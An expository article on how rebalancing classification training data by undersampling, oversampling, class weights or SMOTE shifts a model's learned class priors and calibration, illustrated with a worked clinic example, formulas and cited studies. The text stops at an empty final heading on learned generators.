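# How Rebalancing Training Data Shifts a Model's Learned Priors and Calibration

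## Calibration, class proportions and the ways of rebalancing data

Rebalancing training data means changing how often some kinds of example appear in the data a machine-learning model learns from. Practitioners delete examples, duplicate them, give them extra weight or make new ones. They usually do this for classification problems in which the class of interest is rare, such as fraudulent phone calls, oil slicks in satellite images or an uncommon disease. Developers of language models do something similar when they decide how much of the training text should come from code, web pages or other sources. A model learns from its training data how common each kind of case is, so a side effect of rebalancing is that the model's probabilities reflect the proportions the developer chose, which may be far from those in the world.

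Suppose 100 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a disease. A blood test comes back positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and its result is the only feature a prediction model uses. The class prior, or base rate, is the share of cases that belong to a class, regardless of their features. Here, the prior for the disease is 1%. The class-conditional distributions describe how features vary within each class, which here means the 80% and 10% positive rates. If a developer trains the model on the 100 sick patients and 100 randomly chosen healthy ones, the class prior in the training data rises from 1% to 50%. The class-conditional distributions don't change, since 80 of the sick and about 10 of the healthy still test positive.

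Among all 10,000 patients, 80 of the 1,070 with a positive test are sick, so a model that fits this full set predicts a 7.5% probability of sickness after a positive test. After a negative test, it predicts 0.2% (20 in 8,930). In the balanced set, 80 of the 90 people with a positive test are sick, so a model that fits that set predicts 89% after a positive test and 18% (20 in 110) after a negative one. Only the model that fits the full set gives the right probabilities for the clinic's patients.

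### Measuring a model's probabilities

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to people who have the disease than to people who do not. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk should turn out to be sick. Formally, a model f is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every value s it produces, where X is a patient's features and Y is 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) stress in *Calibration* that a model with good discrimination can still give unreliable risks, because it can overstate every patient's risk and still rank the patients correctly. They give the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. If it greatly overstates the chance, it gives couples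 false hope, however well it ranks them.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. At the clinic, the sick patient has a positive test and the healthy one a negative test in 72% of such pairs. Both have the same result in 26%, and the order is wrong in 2%. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. Both models have this AUROC because both give positive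 tests a higher probability than negative ones, and the AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. For N patients with predicted probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 or 0),

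Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it. Glenn Brier's original 1950 definition adds up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the score, so readers need to check which definition each paper uses before comparing figures. The score also depends on the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate for every patient scores 0.25 when half the patients are sick but 0.0099 when 1% are, so a score close to zero doesn't by itself show that a model predicts a rare disease well.

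Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. The analyst sorts predictions into M bins, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average prediction p̄ₘ in each bin with the observed share of positives ȳₘ:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |ȳₘ − p̄ₘ|

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and errors in opposite directions within one bin can cancel out, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. It is also easy to get a perfect score with a useless model: Silva Filho and colleagues observe that always predicting the base rate gives an ECE of zero. They recommend reading it alongside a measure such as the Brier score.

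ECE gives the size of the error but not its direction, which is why medical statisticians prefer the calibration intercept and slope. Both start from the log-odds of a prediction, log(p/(1 − p)), which can be called L. For the intercept, the analyst takes test data and fits the equation

log-odds of the true outcome = a + L

with a as the only free number. If a is 0, predictions are right on average; if it is negative, they are too high. For the slope, the analyst fits a′ + b·L instead. The ideal b is 1. A value below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, too near 0 or 1, and a value above 1 means that they are too timid. Some papers, among them *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, report the intercept from the equation that also contains b, which gives a different number whenever the slope is not 1.

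Here are all the measures for the clinic's 10,000 patients, with a third model that gives everybody 1%:

| | Trained on all patients | Trained on the balanced set | Always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after a positive test | 7.5% | 89% | 1% |
| Probability after a negative test | 0.2% | 18% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.0094 | 0.109 | 0.0099 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
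| Calibration intercept | 0 | −4.6 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The model trained on the balanced set ranks patients exactly as well as the one trained on all of them, and its slope is perfect. But its intercept is wrong, with every log-odds too high by the same amount. Its Brier score is more than ten times worse than that of a model that ignores the blood test.

A model with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 can still give predictions that are too high in one range and too low in another, so analysts also plot observed frequencies against predicted ones. The strictest standard requires predictions to be right for every possible combination of features, which Van Calster and colleagues (2019) consider utopian.

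### Why people rebalance

Despite what that table shows, there are reasons to train on the balanced set for classification, where a model has to sort patients into "sick" and "healthy" rather than give each a probability.

The most familiar measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. At the clinic, calling everyone healthy is 99% accurate. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) gives a similar example. If 98% of the pixels in a set of mammograms are normal, guessing "normal" every time is 98% accurate but finds no cancer. A learning algorithm that minimises the total number of errors can end up guessing "normal" almost every time. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm.

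Most software calls a case positive when its probability passes 0.5. The model trained on all the clinic's patients never gives a probability above 7.5%, so it flags nobody at that threshold. The model trained on the balanced set flags everyone with a positive test, including 80 of the 100 sick patients and 990 healthy ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 90%, but most doctors would prefer it. A lower threshold on the original model would flag the same 1,070 people, though to a developer who looks only at the final labels, rebalancing appears to have taught the model to find the disease.

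van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, argue that the trouble lies with accuracy and the 0.5 threshold, and that imbalance is no defect of the data. In their view the threshold should follow from the costs of the two errors. Treating everyone above 10%, for example, means accepting up to nine needless treatments for each useful one. This only works if 10% really means 10%. A doctor at the clinic who holds to that rule should not treat on a positive test alone, because the true risk is 7.5% and there would be about twelve needless treatments for each useful one. The balanced model's 89% would lead the same doctor to treat every one of them.

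A better motive for rebalancing is that rare classes can be hard to learn for reasons other than the threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), lists overlap between the classes, noisy examples and a shortage of minority cases. It is less obvious whether resampling helps with any of these, since copying the records of one hundred sick patients adds no new patients.

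### Undersampling, oversampling, class weights and SMOTE

Random undersampling keeps every minority case and deletes majority cases at random until the classes are equal in size. At the clinic, the developer keeps the 100 sick patients and a random 100 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Training is faster, but the model learns from only 2% of the data, which raises the risk of overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training set.

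Random oversampling keeps every record and adds copies of those in the smaller class. The developer draws from the 100 sick patients at random, putting each one back after the draw, until there are 9,900 records of sick patients. Each original then appears 99 times on average, but the copies add no new information. Chawla and colleagues explain the drawback using decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no splits on the features. When many copies sit on the same points, a tree tends to draw small regions around them, and a new patient who resembles the sick ones but matches none of them falls outside those regions.

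Class weights have a similar effect but leave the records unchanged. Training normally minimises a sum of penalties, one for each case, and the developer can multiply each penalty by a weight that depends on the class. The "balanced" setting in the Python library scikit-learn computes this weight as the number of cases divided by the product of the number of classes and the size of the class, according to documentation quoted in the mailing list thread *question about class_weights in LogisticRegression* (2017). For the clinic, this gives 10,000/(2 × 100) = 50 for each sick patient and 10,000/(2 × 9,900), or about 0.505, for each healthy one. Both classes then have a total weight of 5,000, and a sick patient counts 99 times as much as a healthy one, as with the copies.

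SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, makes new minority cases in place of copies. Chawla and colleagues designed it so that a classifier would learn broader regions for the rare class. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a minority case and find its nearest neighbours among the other minority cases, by ordinary straight-line distance between their features. The original version uses five.
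2. Pick one of those neighbours at random.
3. Subtract the case's features from the neighbour's, multiply the difference by a random number between 0 and 1, and add the result to the case.
4. Repeat until there are enough new cases.

As a formula, x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where xᵢ is the original case, xⱼ the neighbour and λ the random number. The worked example in the original paper has a case at (6, 4) and a neighbour at (4, 3). The difference is (−2, −1), so with λ = 0.5 the synthetic case lands at (5, 3.5), halfway along the line between them. (The paper's pseudo-code is slightly at odds with its text here. It draws a fresh random number for each feature, which can put the new case anywhere in the rectangle between the two points.)

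The amount of oversampling is given as a percentage. At 500%, developers add five synthetic cases for each real one, which would turn the clinic's 100 sick patients into 600. Chawla and colleagues combined synthetic cases with random undersampling of the majority, so a developer following them might also cut the healthy patients to 600. The method assumes features that can take intermediate values, such as age or blood pressure. For categorical features, developers round the result or use a variant built for mixed data.

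SMOTE has become the reference method of its kind. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works citing it as of 10 November 2026, half of them outside computer science. They break the method down into six choices, including which cases to start from, which neighbour to pair them with and where to put the new point. SMOTE uses the simplest option for each, and its many later variants change one or more.

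These methods should be applied only to the training data. The test data must keep the clinic's real proportions, or the calibration measures will compare the model with a population that does not exist.

### Proportions in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same decision about proportions at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and acquires most of its knowledge. Midtraining is a shorter phase on more specialised data, often code, mathematics and instructions, which developers still mix with general text. The term has no standard definition, and this one follows *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through example answers and reinforcement learning, which favours behaviour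 that scores well. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), pretraining took 15.1 trillion tokens and midtraining about 1.9 trillion. The set of sources is called the data mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a source's mixture weight as the probability of sampling from it during training, so the weights sum to 1. Developers can keep the corpus as it stands by weighting each source in proportion to its size, or they can upsample some sources at the expense of others. The K2 Team compared one mixture with 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction data against another with 23.0% and 13.1%. A weight of 5% in a run of 10 trillion tokens means 500 billion tokens from that source, so if the source holds only 100 billion, the model is trained on each of its documents five times on average.

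## How changed class proportions shift predicted probabilities

At the clinic, the model trained on balanced data predicted a risk of 89% when the actual risk was 7.5%, and 18% when it was 0.2%. Both errors come from multiplying the odds by the same factor, which follows from Bayes' rule.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If π is the true share of positives and x stands for a patient's features, then

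P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the features x are among the sick than among the healthy. For a positive test it is 80%/10% = 8. The other factor is the odds of sickness before anyone looks at the features, which are 1/99 at the clinic. Multiplying the two gives odds of 8/99, or a probability of 7.5%.

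Now suppose a developer changes the share of positives in the training data from π to π_s and leaves the class-conditional distributions as they were. Statisticians call this a prior shift, or label shift. The likelihood ratio depends only on the class-conditional distributions, so it is still 8, and the only change is that π_s takes the place of π. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives

odds in the rebalanced data = true odds · [π_s/(1 − π_s)] · [(1 − π)/π]

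The multiplier doesn't contain x, so it is the same for every patient. On the log scale it becomes a constant that adds to every prediction, the log-odds offset:

offset = log{[π_s/(1 − π_s)] · [(1 − π)/π]}

Going from 1% to 50% multiplies all odds by 99, and the offset is log 99, or about 4.6. The balanced model's calibration intercept of −4.6 is this offset with the sign reversed. The same multiplication applies to any other risk:

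| True risk | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the balanced data | 9% | 50% | 84% | 92% | 99% |

A patient whose risk equals the base rate always gets a predicted risk of 50%. The error is constant in log-odds but varies widely in probability. It is 9 percentage points for a patient with a true risk of 0.1% and 82 points for one with a true risk of 10%.

For undersampling there is a more direct formula, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (2015). Let β be the share of majority cases that the developer keeps. Among patients with the same features, all of the sick remain, but only a fraction β of the healthy do, so a true risk p becomes

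p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

At the clinic, β is 100/9,900 = 1/99, so the odds are multiplied by 1/β = 99. Random oversampling and balanced class weights also multiply the odds by 99, so all three methods train the model toward the same wrong probabilities.

Since p_s always rises when p rises, patients rank in the same order under the balanced data as under the original data, so the AUROC is also the same.

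The offset is exact only if selection within each class is random. Random undersampling, random oversampling and class weights meet this condition, apart from chance variation in the sample. SMOTE does not, because its interpolated patients change the distribution of features among the sick, as Alsulaimawi (2026) explains in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*. Data collection can also violate the condition. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients are also people who seek health care and have had the right tests, so the two groups differ in more than the disease.

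With random selection, the formulas give the true probabilities in the rebalanced data, but a model can learn them only if it is flexible enough to fit them and has enough data. When all three conditions hold, rebalancing only adds the offset to the model's predictions.

### Case-control studies

Epidemiologists used this result long before machine learning took up rebalancing. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), often in equal numbers. For a rare disease this is far cheaper than following a large population until enough people fall ill. The usual way to analyse the data is logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features:

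log-odds = α + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Adding a constant to the log-odds changes the intercept α but no other coefficient. Researchers can therefore use a sample in which half the people have lung cancer to estimate how much smoking raises the odds of the disease.

The ordinary fitting procedure also works on case-control data, though this is less obvious. The procedure treats the disease as a random outcome for a person with given features, whereas in a case-control study the researchers decide how many sick people to include. J. A. Anderson showed in 1972 that the procedure still works when all features are discrete, as *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000) recounts. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) extended the result to features of any kind and showed that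 the usual standard errors for the odds ratios are also valid. The 2000 paper then gave a detailed proof that the method is efficient, meaning that in large samples no other regular estimator of the feature coefficients has a smaller variance. Estimating the intercept for the whole population also requires knowing how common the disease is. A case-control sample contains no information about this, so the figure has to come from another source, such as a census or a disease register.

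A researcher who knows the true base rate can subtract the offset from the fitted intercept, and the model then gives correct risks for the whole population. King and Zeng introduced this method to the study of war. Their data contained 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 recorded a war. If a researcher kept all 1,042 and an equal number of peaceful records, the odds of war in the sample would be about 291 times too high, and the researcher would need to subtract 5.7 from the intercept.

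Deleting so much data reduces precision only a little. When features are only weakly predictive, the variance of a coefficient is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This sum is 0.0101 with all the clinic's patients, 0.012 with five healthy patients for each sick one, and 0.02 with one for each. The 9,400 healthy patients beyond the first 500 add little. This fits King and Zeng's advice that researchers will seldom want more than about two to five times as many negatives as positives. They estimate that political scientists could save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection this way.

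### Moving the threshold instead

Most developers who rebalance want better decisions, and the offset matters to them because it changes which patients have predicted probabilities above 0.5. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how a change in class proportions corresponds to a change in threshold.

If correct decisions cost nothing, it pays to call a case positive when its probability is above

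p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Suppose, however, that the learning software has a fixed threshold p₀, usually 0.5. Elkan's theorem is that the developer can get the decisions that belong to p* by multiplying the number of negative training examples by

[p*/(1 − p*)] · [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

The theorem can be proved in one line using odds, although Elkan remarks that the proof isn't simple. Multiplying the number of negatives by m divides every case's odds of being positive by m, and the theorem's value of m is the one that changes odds of p*/(1 − p*) to p₀/(1 − p₀).

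For the doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 10%, the theorem gives a factor of 1/9, so the developer should keep 1,100 of the 9,900 healthy patients. In that training set, 80 sick and about 110 healthy patients test positive. The model predicts a 42% risk for patients who test positive, which is below its 50% threshold, so it flags nobody. This is correct because their true risk is 7.5%, below the doctor's 10% threshold.

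The same calculation in reverse converts a factor of 1/99 to a threshold of 1%, so a developer who fully balances the clinic's data and keeps the 0.5 threshold is in effect flagging everyone whose risk is above the base rate. This is the best choice if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) prove in *Reviving Threshold-Moving* that it also maximizes the average of two shares, the share of sick people and the share of healthy people whom the classifier labels correctly. At the clinic that average is 85%, against 50% for a classifier that calls everyone healthy. But many developers balance their data without having either aim in mind, and the 99 then comes from how rare the disease is rather than how much harm each kind of error does.

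The alternative is threshold moving, which means training on the data as they are and then calling a case positive when its probability passes p*. Elkan recommends this over rebalancing, partly because changing the proportions has little effect on some learning methods. A Bayesian classifier, for example, models the features of each class separately, so rebalancing changes only its estimate of the base rate. Threshold moving flags the same patients as the matching amount of rebalancing and, as Intharah and colleagues observe, leaves the probabilities intact. It is also easier to revise, because two doctors who weigh the errors differently can use one model with two thresholds, while rebalancing would require training the model twice.

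In the ideal case, then, moving the threshold can produce any set of decisions that rebalancing can. Undersampling can still save money and computing time because it leaves fewer records to collect and process. Rebalancing is also useful with software that returns only a label, since there is no probability to compare with a new threshold.

### When the model cannot fit the true probabilities

Real models are rarely flexible enough to match the true probabilities everywhere. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and rebalancing then changes more than the intercept. Fithian and Hastie (2013) show this in *Local case-control sampling* with a made-up disease that depends on family history and on eating oatmeal. A tenth of the population has a family history of the disease, and half of the people in each group eat oatmeal. The log-odds in the example correspond to these risks:

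| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Oatmeal | 0.005% | 27% |

(The paper prints 0.37 for the last risk, but its log-odds of −1 corresponds to 0.27, which is also the value that reproduces its results.)

Oatmeal protects most people but is dangerous for those with a family history of the disease. A logistic regression with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history cannot represent this, because it has to give oatmeal the same effect on everyone's log-odds. When the model is fitted to the whole population, the oatmeal coefficient is 1.4, so eating oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 4. When it is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, the coefficient is −0.83, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. Subtracting the offset from the intercept doesn't correct this, because the error is in the oatmeal coefficient.

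The sign flips because logistic regression fits best where probabilities are near 50%. A given change in log-odds moves the probability most there, so errors in log-odds worsen the fit most. In the full population, the only group anywhere near 50% has a risk of 27%, and oatmeal is harmful in that group. Balancing raises that group's risk to about 95% and raises the risk for people without a family history who avoid oatmeal from 0.7% to about 28%. The fit then depends much more on people without a family history, whom oatmeal protects.

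Rebalancing also changes the ranking. Calculated from the risks in the table, the AUROC is 0.85 for the model fitted to the whole population and 0.89 for the one fitted to the balanced sample. The balanced model is right about oatmeal for nine people in ten, but it ranks people with a family history who avoid oatmeal at the top, although their risk is 1.8%, and puts people with a risk of 27% below them. A health service that could screen only 5% of the population would pick the wrong 5%. No threshold on the original model reproduces this ranking, so when the model is misspecified, rebalancing does something that moving the threshold cannot. Whether the new ranking is an improvement depends on which patients the model is for.

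Anyone who undersamples only to save effort can avoid this side effect by weighting each remaining case by the inverse of its chance of selection. This restores the full-population fit on average but makes the estimates noisier. King and Zeng think weighting is usually the better choice when the base rate is known, provided that the analyst also corrects the standard errors. Fithian and Hastie instead fit a rough model first and keep each case with a probability equal to that model's error on it, so a healthy person whom the rough model gives a 2% risk has a 2% chance of staying in the data. They then fit a model to the sample and add the rough model's coefficients to the new ones. If the logistic model is correct, and the rough model is independent of the data and accurate in large samples, the variance of the estimates is exactly twice that of a fit to all the data, even when the sample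 is much smaller.

### When undersampling leaves few examples

Balancing the clinic's data by undersampling makes the model's estimates less stable, but it also spreads low risks apart. For example, risks of 1% and 2% become 50% and 67%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues asked whether the wider gap can make up for the extra noise and improve the ranking.

They consider two cases with similar true probabilities, p₁ and p₂, where p₂ is the higher. A model ranks them wrongly if its estimation errors are larger than the gap between them. If those errors follow a normal distribution with variance ν, the chance of this is

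1 − Φ((p₂ − p₁)/√(2ν))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Undersampling raises the variance to ν_s and stretches the gap by the derivative of p_s with respect to p. It therefore improves the ranking when

β/(p + β(1 − p))² > √(ν_s/ν)

With the clinic's β of 1/99, the left side is about 25 for a patient with a 1% risk, 1.4 at a 7.5% risk and 0.23 at a 20% risk. Above a risk of about 9%, undersampling moves patients' predicted probabilities closer together, so it can only make their ranking worse.

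Whether a stretch of 25 justifies undersampling depends largely on how the learning method makes its errors. Logistic regression estimates log-odds, and converting them to probabilities stretches small errors by the same factor as the gaps between probabilities. The stretch therefore cancels out, but undersampling still discards data, so it cannot improve the ranking of a correctly specified logistic regression. The condition can hold only for methods whose errors grow less than the gaps do.

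Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested the condition on two artificial tasks with overlapping classes, in which they knew the true probabilities. For each task they generated 1,000 training sets of 1,000 cases and estimated the probabilities from the sample means and covariances. They then compared the models' rankings with the true one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With full balancing, the results were:

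| Positives in the task | Test cases | Share of test cases | Correlation without undersampling | Correlation with undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Condition holds | 89% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 5% | Condition fails | 11% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 25% | Condition holds | 66% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 25% | Condition fails | 34% | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The gains are large where the condition holds, and larger in the task with fewer positives. The pattern was similar on real datasets, but the evidence is weaker because their true probabilities are unknown. In their place, the researchers used the predictions of a random forest, an average of many decision trees, trained on the whole dataset. The share of cases that met the condition ranged from over 80% in some datasets to under half in another.

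A developer can't easily use the condition to decide whether to undersample, because checking it requires the probabilities the model is supposed to estimate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend testing different amounts of undersampling on each problem, and see no reason to make full balancing the default.

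## How synthetic minority examples change the data itself

Adding interpolated patients changes the distribution of features among the sick because a point between two patients tends to lie closer to the class average than they do.

In the simplest case, a synthetic value Z lies at a random point between the values X and X′ of two patients drawn independently from a class with variance σ²:

Z = (1 − λ)X + λX′, with λ uniform between 0 and 1

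For a given λ, the variance of Z is [(1 − λ)² + λ²]σ². This is σ² if Z coincides with one of the patients and σ²/2 if it lies halfway between them. Both λ² and (1 − λ)² average 1/3, so overall

Var(Z) = (2/3)σ²

The mean stays the same. Synthetic patients are therefore as sick as real ones on average, but they have a third less variance.

### The effect on the log-odds

Suppose the clinic uses a different blood test, with a numerical result. Results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 among the healthy and 2 among the sick. One percent of patients are sick, and the true log-odds of being sick rise by 2 for each unit of the test result. A developer balances the data by adding 9,800 synthetic sick patients, each with a result picked at random between those of two randomly chosen sick patients. About 99% of the "sick" records are then synthetic.

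Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, derive what a perfectly flexible model would learn from such data. If p(x) is the density of real sick patients at x and p̃(x) that of synthetic ones, their result for the clinic comes to

odds in the balanced data = true odds · 99 · [1/99 + (98/99) · p̃(x)/p(x)]

With copies, p̃ equals p, the bracket is 1 and only the familiar factor of 99 remains. With interpolated patients the bracket depends on x:

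| Test result | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.14% | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |
| Log-odds added by copies | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Log-odds added by interpolated patients | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The log-odds now rise by 2.7 between results of 0 and 1 but by only 1.3 between 3 and 4. The error isn't constant, so subtracting 4.6 from every prediction would not correct it. A logistic regression can only fit a straight line to this curve, with a slope of about 2.4. The classes look better separated than they are, and the model's predictions are too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 0.83.

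### Near neighbours and the number of features

SMOTE pairs each patient with a near neighbour rather than a random one, so their values tend to be similar. If the two values have correlation ρ and the same mean and variance, the variance of the synthetic value becomes

Var(Z) = σ²(2 + ρ)/3

At ρ = 0.9 the loss is only 3%. With a single blood test and 100 sick patients, each patient's nearest neighbours have almost the same result as the patient, so SMOTE would do much less damage than in the table.

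This protection weakens as the number of features grows, because two patients who are close overall can still differ a lot on any one feature. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, found in simulations that a patient and their neighbour are nearly independent when there are very many features, so the figure of 2/3 applies to such data but not to data with few features.

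Elreedy and Atiya (2019), in *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance*, measured the loss in between. They drew small samples from three large datasets, applied SMOTE and compared the total variance of the synthetic points with that of the full dataset. On credit card data the results were:

| Features used | 3 | 5 | 10 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance lost | 11% | 16% | 23% | 28% |

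Increasing the number of minority cases from 50 to 500 reduced the loss on the same data only from 32% to 27%. Choosing among more neighbours increased the loss, from 25% with one neighbour to 30% with twenty. The other two datasets showed the same trends. For a normally distributed class, Elreedy and Atiya's approximate formula subtracts the same amount from the variance of every feature, so the features that vary least lose the largest share of their variance.

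Lost variance also distorts distances. If every feature has variance 1, the squared distance from a new patient to a real sick one averages 2 per feature, but to a synthetic one it averages only 1 + 2/3. With 300 independent, normally distributed features, the typical distance is 24.5 to a real sick patient and 22.4 to a synthetic one, while individual distances vary by only about 1. In Blagus and Lusa's simulation with 300 features, the nearest neighbour of any new case was synthetic even though the two classes did not differ, so a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label would classify everyone as sick.

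Synthetic cases are not independent of the cases they come from. Treating them as new patients in a statistical test increases the sample size and reduces the variance, which makes differences between the classes look more certain than they are.

Changing where the new points land can undo the contraction. Elreedy and Atiya suggest letting λ exceed 1, so that some points land beyond the neighbour. For independent pairs, drawing λ uniformly between 0 and 1.5 restores the full variance. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, instead draw each new point from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of a patient and its neighbours. This distribution has the same variance as a random pick from that group, so for independent patients it also preserves the variance of the class. But a distribution with the right variance can still have the wrong shape,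 which leaves the log-odds distorted.

### What the synthetic distribution looks like

Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov (2023), in *A theoretical distribution analysis of synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE)*, derive the exact density of SMOTE's points. Take a patient at x and a possible synthetic point z at distance s from it, with N minority cases, K neighbours and d features. The density at z is

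((N − 1)/K) · ∫ q(r) · p(x + ru) · r^(d−2)/s^(d−1) dr, for r from s to infinity

Here u is the direction from x to z, and p(x + ru) is the density of real cases at distance r in that direction. A case there can serve as the partner only if it is among the K nearest, and q(r) is the probability that at most K − 1 of the other N − 2 cases lie closer. The last factor comes from geometry: lines from x to its neighbours fan out, so synthetic points are densest near x. Averaging over x gives the density of all synthetic points. (The published version has a factor of N − K where its own derivation gives N − K − 1, a difference of about 4% for 30 cases and three neighbours.)

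The formula agreed closely with simulations of 50 million synthetic points. When the class was spread evenly over a disk and had 30 or 50 real cases, the synthetic density was also close to the true one. This was a favourable test, however, because the data had only two features and no dense centre towards which points could contract.

The distortion disappears as the number of minority cases, n, grows. Sakho and colleagues prove that the distribution of SMOTE's points converges to that of the class, provided that K/n goes to zero, as it does for the default K of 5. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) also proves convergence, both in probability and in mean. But Sakho and colleagues also show that each synthetic point converges to the real case it started from, which makes the result less reassuring. In the limit, SMOTE reproduces the distribution of the class by copying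 its members, much as random oversampling does.

The speed depends on the number of features. The typical distance between a synthetic point and its original, relative to the size of the region that the class occupies, is of order (K/n)^(1/d). For the clinic's 100 sick patients and five neighbours, this gives 0.22 with two features and 0.74 with ten. With ten features, the clinic would need 16 million sick patients to bring the distance down to 0.22. As the number of features grows or the number of cases shrinks, SMOTE goes from producing near-copies to producing new points from a distorted distribution.

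Interpolation also can't produce a patient more extreme than all the real ones. Sakho and colleagues prove that the synthetic density falls to zero at the boundary if the class fills a ball and its density stays above some positive minimum throughout. The theorem alone doesn't show that this matters much. For a class spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions, with 100 cases and five neighbours, their bound drops below the true density only within about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the edge. Using more neighbours (a larger K) makes the synthetic points more varied but widens the affected layer.

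### SMOTE compared with plain copies

SMOTE was meant to avoid the drawbacks of duplication, but its new points distort the data. To help judge whether they are worth the distortion, Xia and Klusowski's analysis compares the two methods by excess loss, which is how far a model's average loss on a balanced population exceeds the lowest achievable. This measures the quality of the probabilities separately from the offset, which both methods add.

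For copies, their upper bound is about the same, up to logarithmic factors, as for a fresh balanced sample twice the size of the minority class, which at the clinic would be 200 patients. The bound for SMOTE adds a term of order (K/n)^(1/d), the same quantity that governs the distance between synthetic points and their originals. Ahmad, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, obtain a term with the same exponent under different assumptions.

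A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger loss. Xia and Klusowski's bound for SMOTE includes another term that grows as 5^d, which makes it too loose to predict the loss with ten features and 100 cases. It also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the features, which rules out decision trees. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025) give firmer evidence in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, where they prove a lower bound. For any fixed model that meets their conditions, the average loss on synthetic cases differs from the average on real ones by at least order (K/n)^(1/d). With more than two features, this difference exceeds chance variation in large samples. The main condition is that the changes in loss from moving patients towards their neighbours do not cancel out.

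Xia and Klusowski also ran simulations with logistic regression on two normally distributed classes, one of which made up 10% of the data. SMOTE had a larger excess loss than copying minority examples in almost every setting, and the gap grew with the number of features. Once the number of features was moderately large, the gap also grew with the sample size. They recommend copying unless the data have few features.

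### Learned generators

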